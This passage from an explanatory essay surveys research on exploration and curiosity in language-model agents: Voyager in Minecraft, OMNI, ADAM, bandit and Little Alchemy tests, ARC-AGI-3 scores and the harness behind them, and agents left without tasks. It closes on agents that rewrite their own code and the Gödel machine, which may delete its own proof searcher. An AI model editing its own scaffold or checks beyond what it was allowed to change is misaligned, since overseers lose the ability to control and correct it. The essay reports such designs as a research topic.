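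A second prompt asks GPT-4 for a program that does the task. In one example from the paper, the first attempt to make a stone shovel fails, and a game message shows that the character needs two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks to make the sticks. The scaffold copies this message into the next prompt, and GPT-4 adds lines that count the sticks and, if necessary, collect a log, cut it into planks and turn the planks into sticks. Wang and colleagues had written these messages into the ready-made commands, so the model gets a specific reason for each failure. GPT-4 also corrects its programs using errors from the program interpreter. When it tried to make an "acacia axe", the interpreter returned an error because no such item existed, and the next version made a wooden axe.

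Then another instance of GPT-4, the critic, reads the task and the character's inventory and decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the critic suggests what to do. Voyager needs a general judge because nobody can write success checks for tasks the agent hasn't invented yet. The critic makes mistakes. For example, it sometimes failed to accept spider string in the inventory as proof that the character had beaten a spider.

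If the agent hasn't passed the critic's check after four rounds of writing and running code, the scaffold adds the task to the list of failures and gets another from the curriculum. The agent may retry the failed task later.

If the critic accepts the result, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and a separate model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The scaffold stores the program under that embedding. For each later task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan, and the scaffold embeds the plan together with feedback from the game and fetches the five skills with the closest embeddings. GPT-4 can then reuse or adapt them. In 309 test searches, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time.

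Saved programs can also call one another, so a short new program can do a long job. For example, the program for smelting raw iron first checks for a furnace, and if the character doesn't have one, it runs another program that makes one. But the smelting program always smelts five pieces and always burns coal, although the prompt specified code general enough to reuse. The agent has to write a new program to smelt eight pieces.

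### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues ran each method three times for 160 prompting iterations, each one round of writing and running code. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items in the three runs, an average of 63. The best competitor was AutoGPT, an open-source agent that splits a large goal into smaller ones. It collected 11, 22 and 25. Two other agents, ReAct and Reflexion, never collected more than five.

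All three competitors were told to explore the world and get as many items as possible, so an agent needs more than a broad goal to do well. But they were built for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft. An agent designed for the game might have done better.

The three Voyager runs progressed in much the same way. They had thirty items in common, including a complete set of iron armour. The other items depended largely on where the character was. For example, one run obtained cactus and bamboo, and another obtained amethyst.

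Voyager made its first wooden tool after 6 iterations on average, its first stone tool after 11 and its first iron tool after 21, and it made all three in every run. It made a diamond tool in only one run, after 102 iterations. AutoGPT needed 92, 94 and 135 iterations for wood, stone and iron, and never made a diamond tool. Wang and colleagues report that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster. Voyager was clearly faster, but the exact ratio means little because AutoGPT's average of 92 had a spread of 72 over three runs.

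To test whether the skills carried over, Wang and colleagues put the character in a new world with an empty inventory and set four tasks: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Each method had three attempts at each task and 50 iterations per attempt. The last four columns give the average number of iterations.

| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
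|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 12 of 12 | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| Voyager without its skill library | 11 of 12 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's skill library | 4 of 12 | 39 | 30 | never | 30 |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 12 | never | never | never | never |

The library of saved programs reduced Voyager's work by about a third and also helped another agent, AutoGPT. But Voyager without the library still succeeded 11 times out of 12, so most of its ability to do the new tasks came from GPT-4 and the feedback loop. The new world had a different map but the same recipes, so GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft carried over along with the skills.

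### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and measure the drop in performance. When they replaced the curriculum with a random one, the agent found 93% fewer items, only about four. The random curriculum chose from 101 items that Voyager had already obtained, so every task was possible in principle. The agent failed because the tasks came in the wrong order. For example, it might be asked for a diamond sword before it had a wooden pickaxe. Much of Voyager's success therefore comes from choosing tasks within reach, which requires knowing how items in the game depend on one another.

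A curriculum written by people also did worse than GPT-4's, but this comparison is weak. The human list had only ten tasks, all steps toward getting a diamond, so an agent that followed it had little chance to collect many different things.

Removing the critic reduced the number of items discovered by 73%, to about 17. Without a critic, the agent spent four rounds on every task, even when the first program had worked, so it could try at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations. Some of the loss therefore came from wasted time. The critic also keeps broken programs out of the library, and the experiment can't separate this benefit from the time saved.

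Without a skill library, Voyager kept up at first and then levelled off. It reached stone tools in 9 iterations, compared with 11 for the full system, but took 29 instead of 21 to reach iron. The late plateau is the best evidence that Voyager's gains build on one another, since later items take many steps and saved programs can supply most of them. One of three runs with the library produced a diamond tool and none of the three without it did, but a difference that small could be chance. Wang and colleagues say that the agent keeps making discoveries, but 160 iterations are too few to show where the full system would level off.

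The model that writes the code mattered more than the critic. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 only for writing code, the agent found about 11 items, even though GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results. The scaffold adds a great deal, but it relies on abilities that GPT-4 already had.

### Whether Voyager is curious

Wang and colleagues describe the curriculum as driven by curiosity and compare it to novelty search, a kind of algorithm that favours behaviour unlike what came before. The description fits from the outside, since nobody picks the individual tasks and the agent keeps looking for things it hasn't found.

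Voyager seeks new things because its prompt instructs GPT-4 to "discover as many diverse things as possible" and to propose a next task that is "novel and interesting". The prompt doesn't define "interesting", so GPT-4 has to rely on what it absorbed from its training text, which included a good deal about Minecraft. This is also why it sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game but sounds plausible because iron and golden swords did. The order of tasks depends largely on the tech tree, since a player has to make a stone pickaxe before an iron one.

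Like other agents with frozen weights, Voyager has no reward for prediction error or learning progress. The lists of completed and failed tasks provide GPT-4 with only a rough measure of what the agent can do.

The prompt also forbids building, planting and trading tasks, because GPT-4 couldn't see the screen and the critic could not have checked them. Human players spend much of their time in Minecraft building things, but this rule meant that Voyager never set itself a building task. It could build a house and a portal when people broke the work into steps or criticised its attempts.

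In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) gave Voyager screenshots, replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, and removed the prompt lines that discouraged building. They also changed its goal to "build as many diverse things as possible". The new agent spent its time building and gathered materials mainly for that. In 12 runs of 50 iterations each, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures. Because Smyth and Suglia changed several things at once, this isn't a clean test of the new goal. It still shows that people could redirect the agent's apparent interests by editing text, without any retraining. A drive built into a learner's reward function, like the one Byrnes expects in brain-like AGI, would be harder to redirect once it had shaped what the learner wants.

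The structures were simple and resembled the examples in the prompts. The example task given to the curriculum was a wooden pole three blocks high. In a separate test of building skill, the agent made ten attempts at each of five structures that Smyth and Suglia had chosen. It succeeded with 7 poles, 6 staircases, 2 walls, 2 pyramids and 1 portal. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the agent built more staircases than walls because the instructions described a staircase as three pillars of different heights. If so, the agent relied partly on a human hint that a more capable agent would not have needed.

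They also checked the critic's decisions by hand. It accepted 20 of the 50 attempts, 18 of them correctly. Both errors were among the four pyramids it accepted. A critic's acceptances can thus be 90% correct overall but only half correct on hard tasks, where errors would matter most if the agent saved the programs for reuse.

Replacing GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o didn't make Voyager better at gathering resources, its original task. With only the minimum prompt changes and no screenshots, the GPT-4o version needed 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 for the original. It made an iron pickaxe in two of three runs. Smyth and Suglia suspect that Wang and colleagues had tuned the prompts to GPT-4. They didn't test this, but if they are right, part of Voyager's performance came from people refining the prompts.

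### Language models as judges of what is interesting

In Voyager, the same frozen model chooses the tasks and carries them out. Other researchers use a language model only to suggest goals and train a separate system to pursue them. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) applies this approach in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, suggests goals that suit the agent's situation, and the agent gets a reward whenever it does something close to one of them. This reward takes the place of a curiosity reward. About 5% of the suggested goals were impossible under the game's rules.

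*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness of learning-progress rewards that Byrnes's example of the clouds also illustrates. An agent given such rewards may keep arranging cutlery in slightly different ways. Zhang and colleagues say that attempts to define interestingness by a formula have gone wrong because the learner finds ways to score well without doing anything worthwhile. They therefore ask a language model to judge what is interesting, since it was trained on a great deal of text reflecting what people find interesting or boring.

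Their first experiment used Crafter. They counted 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated these with different numbers ("collect 5 wood"), and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The agent was a neural network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. A learning-progress schedule gave each task a weight. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, was given the tasks the agent could do well and marked the others as interesting or boring. They then multiplied the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

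If the agent is progressing equally fast on all 105 possible tasks, the 15 interesting ones get 14% of the practice without the language model (15/105) and more than 99% with it (15/(15 + 90 × 0.001)).

The table gives typical results from ten runs of each method. Zhang and colleagues used a lenient threshold, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the agent chose what to practise | Tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
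|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the language model | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The agent with the language model also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them, probably because an agent that can collect wood reliably can also collect it five times. It did almost as well as an agent with a perfect list of the interesting tasks. The same ranking held in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions, but there the agent with the language model learned only 8 of 1,364 tasks.

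These results are good evidence that a language model can recognise pointless repetition, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a promising new idea, because people had decided in advance which tasks were interesting and the prompt included examples of good choices. It's much easier to see that collecting five logs is a dull variation on collecting one than to see which of two unfamiliar experiments will lead to useful discoveries.

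In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the fixed list and had GPT-4 invent the tasks, in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR. GPT-4 also wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed each task. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple. GPT-4 recommended simple interactions, but then proposed slicing the potato with the knife, which looks harder than picking up the apple. The learning-progress schedule limits the damage from such errors, because it gives little practice to tasks on which the agent isn't improving. The agent learned more tasks than two versions that practised random ones, but this is a weak comparison because most of the random tasks were too difficult.

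In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) also let the model create the world in which the task takes place. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its learners have solved or failed. A language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes a program that builds the bridge, moves its parts, rewards progress and ends the attempt when the learner falls off. If the program doesn't compile, the model can try to repair it up to five times.

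A second check then compares the proposed task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher searching the literature after having an idea. If the task passes, a simulated robot with six possible actions practises it by reinforcement learning, and an automatic detector checks whether the robot has succeeded. Both successes and failures go into the archive and influence later proposals.

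Faldor and colleagues say that OMNI-EPIC could in principle create any task that a computer can simulate. The version they built writes code for one physics simulator and trains a separate specialist for each task, so no single learner can do everything in the growing archive. The standard of interestingness is also fixed, because a model with frozen weights applies it. The model's judgements change as the archive fills up, but it does not learn a new sense of what is worth doing from the learners' experience. Yu, Gong and colleagues point out in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) that none of Voyager, OMNI and OMNI-EPIC rewrites its own improvement mechanism.

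### Worlds whose rules the model has not read about

GPT-4's training data included text about Minecraft, so Voyager's results don't show how much the agent discovered and how much it recalled. Researchers can separate the two by changing a game's rules so that the model's prior knowledge becomes useless or misleading.

*Mars* (2024) alters the game Crafter so that its rules contradict common sense. GPT-4 already knew most of the ordinary rules, and it correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the ordinary game. In one type of altered world, an agent did worse when its prompt included the ordinary rules. The proposed explanation is that the reminder made it harder for the model to learn from what happened in the game.

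Yu and Lu (2024) tested their agent, ADAM, in a version of Minecraft where they had removed some recipe requirements and added others. The other agents, including Voyager, got no further than raw iron within the step limit. ADAM reached diamonds and obtained raw iron 4.6 times faster than the best of the others.

ADAM succeeds because its scaffold makes it do experiments. It is given letters in place of the actions' names, so it has to find out what each action does. It tries an action several times while its character carries every item the agent has seen so far, and it records what the character gains and loses. A language model then guesses which items the action requires, and ADAM tests the guess by removing one item at a time. For example, the model may guess that making planks takes a log and a crafting table. The character can't make planks without the log but can without the table,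 so ADAM keeps only the log as a requirement. After working through all the available actions, ADAM has a diagram of the tech tree, which it uses to plan.

In the crafting-table example, the language model guessed wrong and the experiment corrected it. This shows that a frozen model can learn unfamiliar rules if something forces it to test its assumptions, but in ADAM that something is a procedure Yu and Lu wrote. ADAM can also start an experiment with any items it has already discovered, which no ordinary player can do. And the rules it learns are new facts about logs and tables, which the model already understands, so ADAM's success doesn't count against Byrnes's claim that such a model can't form new layers of concepts.

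The strongest recent test is from July 2026. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, study whether agents discover a tool that nobody has told them to build. They divide the process into coming to hold the parts, building the tool, and succeeding with it. The agent can also succeed without the tool, by slow and repetitive work, which they call grinding. The chance of success is then

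$$S = C \cdot R \cdot E + G$$

Here $C$ is the chance that the agent at some point holds all the parts, and $R$ is the chance that it builds the tool once it holds them. $E$ is the chance that it succeeds once it has built the tool, and $G$ is the chance that it succeeds without building it. They call $C$ curiosity and $R$ recognition, but $C$ measures what the agent ends up holding and doesn't imply any inner drive.

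They apply the formula to Voyager with the task of getting rotten flesh, which zombies drop when they die. Curiosity is the chance of meeting a zombie, recognition is the chance of realising that zombies drop the flesh, and efficiency, their name for $E$, is the chance of killing one. Recognition was trivial because GPT-4's training text covered zombies, but a human beginner would have had to find out what they drop.

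To make recognition matter, they built a game with 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door produces a shard and the key to a random door, which may be a key the agent already has. There are up to four types of shard, and one particular pair of types combines into a machine that produces the key to any door on demand. The scaffold renames all the objects with random letters in each game, so the agent can't infer what an object does from its name.

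The agent's action budget is set so that grinding is possible but risky. With ten doors, an agent that only examines doors needs 29.3 examinations on average to collect every key, and ten more actions to use them. The budget is 20% above this total, or 47 actions.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues ran 180 games with each model, testing three from Anthropic (from smallest to largest, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and several sizes of the open Qwen models. Larger models generally won more often and tended to be better at gathering the parts and using the machine. But recognition fell as models got larger. Opus built the machine less often than Haiku, and the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights built it less often than the one with 4 billion.

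In a second test, Qwen models had to do long division and could call up to 20 unfamiliar tools, one of which would return the answer. The larger models again found the useful tool less often.

More capable models may score lower on recognition for reasons other than a loss of curiosity. An agent scores low if it doesn't see that it could build something, but also if it sees this and decides to do the task the long way. A strong model that can keep track of many keys, or divide large numbers by hand, has less need to take a chance on an unknown tool.

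In an invented example, a small model has $C = 0.9$, $R = 0.5$, $E = 0.8$ and $G = 0.30$, so it wins 66% of its games. A larger model has the same $C$ and $E$ but builds less and grinds better, with $R = 0.2$ and $G = 0.55$. It wins 69%, even though its recognition is less than half the small model's.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues deliberately kept grinding possible so that building would be a real choice. A version with a budget too small for grinding would set $G$ close to zero. If the large models then built the machine as often as the small ones, their low recognition would have reflected a preference for the safer route. If they still didn't build it, they would be failing to detect something that smaller models detect.

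## Tests of whether language models explore without being told to

An agent may open every drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen for different reasons, and the behavior alone doesn't show which one applies. Someone may have asked it for a spoon. Its model may have been trained on thousands of stories in which people in strange kitchens open the drawers, and it may be continuing the pattern. Or it may have an inner signal, such as a reward for learning progress, that makes finding out what is in the drawers worthwhile in itself. Only the inner signal is curiosity in the sense that Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI.

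Changing the conditions can help show why an agent explores. An agent that explores for the sake of a task should stop when exploring hurts its performance on the task more than it helps. If the agent explores out of a habit learned from training text, rewording the prompt should change its exploration. An agent driven by an inner signal should go on exploring when nobody has given it a task or mentioned exploration.

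### Buttons with unknown odds

In the simplest tests, called multi-armed bandits after the slot machine, an agent chooses repeatedly among several buttons, each of which gives a reward with a fixed but hidden probability. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, used five buttons, one that gave a reward 60% of the time and four that did so 40% of the time. The agent usually had 100 presses. It could learn about a button only by pressing it, so it sometimes had to press one that looked poor.

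An algorithm that never does this can easily get stuck on a worse button. Suppose it presses each button once and from then on always picks the one with the best average. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time. If at least one other button gives a reward on its first press, which happens 87% of the time, that button's average stays above zero, and the algorithm never goes back to the best one. It therefore gets stuck at the start in about 35% of games (0.4 × 0.87), and it can also get stuck later.

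Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Llama 2 with many different prompts, and compared them with standard algorithms but not with people. In 50% of runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. The algorithm that always picks the button with the best average so far failed this way in 48% of runs, and two algorithms designed to explore failed in 1% and 2%. Some other GPT-4 set-ups avoided getting stuck but pressed all the buttons about equally often to the end, so they never used what they had found.

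In the only set-up that worked, the prompt hinted that GPT-4 should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and replaced the raw list of results with a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each. In longer games of 200 presses, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half in 3% of 40 runs with the summary and 12% without it.

This design tests whether a model can explore when doing so raises its reward. It doesn't test whether the model would explore for its own sake, and these models are now old. But the results do show how a prompt can supply a missing signal of uncertainty. UCB, one of the two successful algorithms, has such a signal built in: it adds a bonus to each button's average that shrinks as the button is pressed more. The successful prompt gave GPT-4 the counts needed to work out a similar bonus. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn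 that this may not carry over to problems with many options, where an agent tries each one only a few times and averages reveal little. They also cite earlier work in which neural networks learned to explore by training on the records of reinforcement learners, though that training tends to be expensive and may suit only one kind of task.

### Combining elements in Little Alchemy 2

Once an agent has found the best button, it has no reason to explore further. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses Little Alchemy 2, a game in which there is nearly always more to find. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to make new ones. For example, water and fire make steam. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs, about 1.3%, make anything.

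Each model had 500 attempts and read the rules, its current elements and the results of its earlier attempts. Pan and colleagues compared the models with records of 29,493 human players.

| Player | Average number of elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People, within 500 attempts | 42 |
| o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length | 177 |

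The comparison with people is imperfect because 90% of them stopped before 500 attempts. People made 159 recorded attempts each on average (about 4.7 million in total) and found 51 elements. That is about one new element for every three attempts, close to o1's rate and far better than GPT-4o's one in fourteen. New elements get harder to find as a game goes on, so o1 did very well to keep up that rate for 500 attempts, though people, unlike the models, could quit when they got bored.

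Pan and colleagues then asked what guided the choices. One possibility is uncertainty, which favours elements that the player has rarely used. They measured it as

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ is how many of them used element $e$. After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used scores 2.1 and one used nine times scores 0.7. The other possibility is empowerment, which favours elements that open up many further combinations. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a player guided by empowerment would try to make a human first.

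People's choices reflected both uncertainty and empowerment. Most models' choices reflected uncertainty and hardly any empowerment, while o1 relied on both more than people did. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, pushed the other models further towards rarely used elements. This moderately improved their scores but did not make them rely more on empowerment. A scaffold could easily calculate $U_e$ from the game record and put it in the prompt as a curiosity signal, but the models already favoured uncertain choices. Most of them failed to favour elements that would lead to further discoveries, and a signal for that is much harder to calculate. Pan and colleagues took their empowerment values from a neural network that other researchers had trained on the game.

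They also examined the larger Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features that are easier to interpret. The features that best matched uncertainty, the model's choices and empowerment were in layers 2, 1 and 72, respectively. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model decides too early. The layer positions are limited evidence for this, because the output comes from the top layer and an early feature can predict a choice without determining it. Switching features off gave better evidence. When they switched off the empowerment feature, the model's choices reflected empowerment even less. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of its moves invalid, which suggests that this feature does much more than track uncertainty.

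The game can't show whether models explore unprompted, because the instructions were to find new elements. Models can also do well by using knowledge from training text, since the recipes mostly follow common sense and players have posted lists of them online. The analysis of Llama's internals comes closer to testing for an inner signal, but it found only that the network represents uncertainty, which is different from a reward for reducing it.

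### ARC-AGI-3 and its hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and describes it in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game starts with an easy level from which a player can pick up the basic rules, and later levels combine those rules.

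The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and anything close to an existing game, so a model can't rely on recipes from its training text as it could in Minecraft or Little Alchemy. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the colours although the prompt didn't contain them, which suggests that it had trained on similar puzzles. The foundation therefore keeps most of the new games private. It published 25, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and reserves 55 more for its competition.

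The agent's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The foundation says agents choose targets partly from their "own intrinsic drive", but they start with the goal of winning and have to discover how to achieve it.

Scores depend on how few actions an agent needs. In the version of the formula given in *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that plays these games, the score for level $l$ is

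$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a_l$ is the agent's number of actions and $h_l$ is the number taken by a typical successful human player. The game score weights each level by its number, so later levels count more, and unfinished levels score zero. Suppose a typical successful player takes 20 actions on each level of a six-level game. An agent takes 20 actions on the first level and 40 on each of the next two, but never finishes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, about 11%. If it had taken 20 actions on each of those three levels, it would have scored 29%.

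This makes the benchmark a good test of efficient exploration but a poor test of curiosity, because an agent that worked out a level and then kept pressing things to see what they did would lose points.

The foundation includes a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that everyone succeeds. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

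### Scores from March to September 2026

The table gives scores on the semi-private games, all with the standard harness. "Harness" is the benchmark's word for the scaffold.

| Time in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
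| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figures come from the foundation's revised paper. Early reports differed slightly, and Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gave the best score as 0.37%. The spring scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently.

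On 3 September, the day Astra's release began, ARC Prize published a second score for it, 99.9%. Astra got the two scores on the same games but with different harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the harnesses differed.

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the reasoning it writes in its replies. Suppose it works out on its twelfth move that a red block opens the door unless a blue block is beside it. If its reply leaves this out, it has to work out the rule again on the thirteenth move. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for long conversations to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense the history when it gets too long.

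| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores are therefore each harness's best result, at different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the gap is 36 points. Astra did better with no extra reasoning on the adapter than at full effort on the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so keeping earlier conclusions helped more than thinking harder about each move.

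OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both limits removed, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stands to gain from this finding, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same pattern.

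Whether the higher score is fair depends on what a harness adds. Before launch, the foundation gave Opus 4.6 a harness that researchers had built with certain public games in mind. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. That harness contained human knowledge that worked only on some games, whereas the Provider Adapter preserves what the model has worked out for itself. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and rules out harnesses made for the benchmark, though he concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now reports both the standard score, which is better for comparing companies, and the adapter score, which is closer to what a user of the product would get.

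Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, compared with the official 30.16%. The higher score is self-reported, and the two may come from different sets of games, since outside teams normally have access only to the easier public ones.

Astra's results change what the earlier low scores seem to mean. With the adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to still need more exploration than people even after they learned to win. Much of Astra's shortfall on the standard harness came from losing information it had already found. This is encouraging for self-directed agents in one respect, because memory is the part of the problem that a scaffold can improve.

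ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is far more open-ended, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces another test of rule discovery, argues that ARC-AGI-3 is hard partly because models have to read the picture, and that its underlying ideas are simpler than those in DiG-bench's own games. ARC Prize thinks perception isn't what holds models back, since Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to win one game with the right harness. That may not be true of the other games, so both views could be partly right.

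### How people and models explore the same games

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects recordings of people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3, because moves alone don't reveal what a player is thinking, and compares them with the records of language-model agents. Both groups often tested hypotheses, but people explored without a concrete hypothesis more often than the agents did, for example by pressing a key just to see what would happen.

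This may reflect the human drive that Byrnes describes. It could also come from the method, since people may have hunches that they don't put into words, while developers train models to write out reasons for what they do. And a player with no idea how to win may press keys at random because she can't think of anything better to do. Researchers could test whether people explore for its own sake by letting them continue after winning and seeing whether they try the objects they hadn't needed.

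During these games, Astra made up a compact shorthand in its notes for tracking objects, positions and planned moves. In one line, it planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. In a small way, this notation matches Byrnes's worry about concepts that programmers did not put in. But the model already had the ideas of length, position and order of moves, and people can read the notes with some effort. Astra applied familiar ideas to an unfamiliar world very efficiently, and the games don't require it to form new kinds of ideas.

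### Agents with nothing to do

The tests described so far gave the agent a goal. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop that passed the final text of each cycle to the agent as a note for the next. The agents could only save and search memories and send messages to a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in all. The study had no human comparison.

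The runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent invented a project. For example, one run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, moved on to an algorithm in which ants leave signals that repel others, and ended with a program. The agent could not run the program, but found four errors by reasoning through it. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, incorrectly predicted its own next action. In the other seven, the agent turned to philosophical questions about its own nature.

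The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's models were projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical. Szeider ran every model at a temperature of 0.2 or less, which makes repeated runs more alike and may explain part of this consistency. Temperature can't explain all of it, because Grok 4 ran at zero and its three runs fell into three different patterns.

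Szeider's agents had no task, but their prompt did ask them to explore. It called the agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the agent was there for unguided exploration. An agent that did nothing would therefore have been disobeying its instructions. The agents had no outside world to investigate, which may be one reason so many wrote about themselves.

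Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for this behavior is that the models trained on human writing, and the evidence fits. During its run, the Gemini agent gave a good textbook definition of curiosity as a drive to reduce uncertainty by seeking new information, but nothing in its scaffold measured uncertainty or rewarded reducing it. This design can detect habits that a model brings from training, and it revealed strong ones that differ between companies, but it can't distinguish those habits from an inner signal.

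### What would reveal an inner signal

A better test would give agents as much freedom as Szeider did, but without his hints. Researchers could put an agent in a simulation of the room with the lever, the coin and the puzzle from the toy example of curiosity rewards. The prompt would describe the controls and allow the agent to end the session at any time, without mentioning exploration. Researchers would then repeat the test with different wordings of the prompt. If the agent tried everything with one wording and left at once with another, most of its exploration would be due to the prompt.

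An agent with a reward for learning progress would go from the lever to the puzzle and ignore the coin, whatever the wording. But a capable language model might do the same because it had read how good scientists work, so this result would not be conclusive. Researchers would have to change something inside the system, as Pan and colleagues did when they switched off features in Llama. With a reinforcement learner that has a curiosity reward, they can simply set the reward to zero, retrain the learner and see how much of its exploration disappears. A frozen language model has no separate reward to set to zero, so researchers would first have to find an internal feature that drives exploration, then show that switching it off stops the exploration without damaging everything else. The attempt with Llama's uncertainty feature failed at this second step.

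## Agents that rewrite their own code

Voyager adds programs to its library but does not change its prompts, its critic or the loop that connects them. A coding agent can edit its own scaffold, and an edit that makes it a better programmer may also make it better at the next edit. The agent needs a way to tell good edits from bad ones, because a bad edit can leave it unable to edit anything.

### Proving that a change helps

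Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed an early form of curiosity reward in 1991, described the Gödel machine in *Goedel Machines* (2003). It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

The machine's original software contains axioms, or statements it takes as true. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber explains that the axioms describe the hardware, the software itself and what the designers know about the environment. The software also includes a goal in the form of a utility function, such as the machine's expected total future reward. A proof searcher works systematically through pairs, each consisting of a proof and a new program. The machine switches to a new program when the searcher finds a proof that doing so will increase utility.

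Suppose a Gödel machine has 1,000 lists left to sort and its proof searcher finds a faster sorting program. Installing the program takes 10 seconds, and it saves one second per list, so the machine can prove a net gain of 990 seconds. It must also prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, since it might soon find an even faster program. Because the proof has to cover that alternative, Schmidhuber can claim that each rewrite is globally optimal. The machine may delete its proof searcher if it can prove that further searching would waste time.

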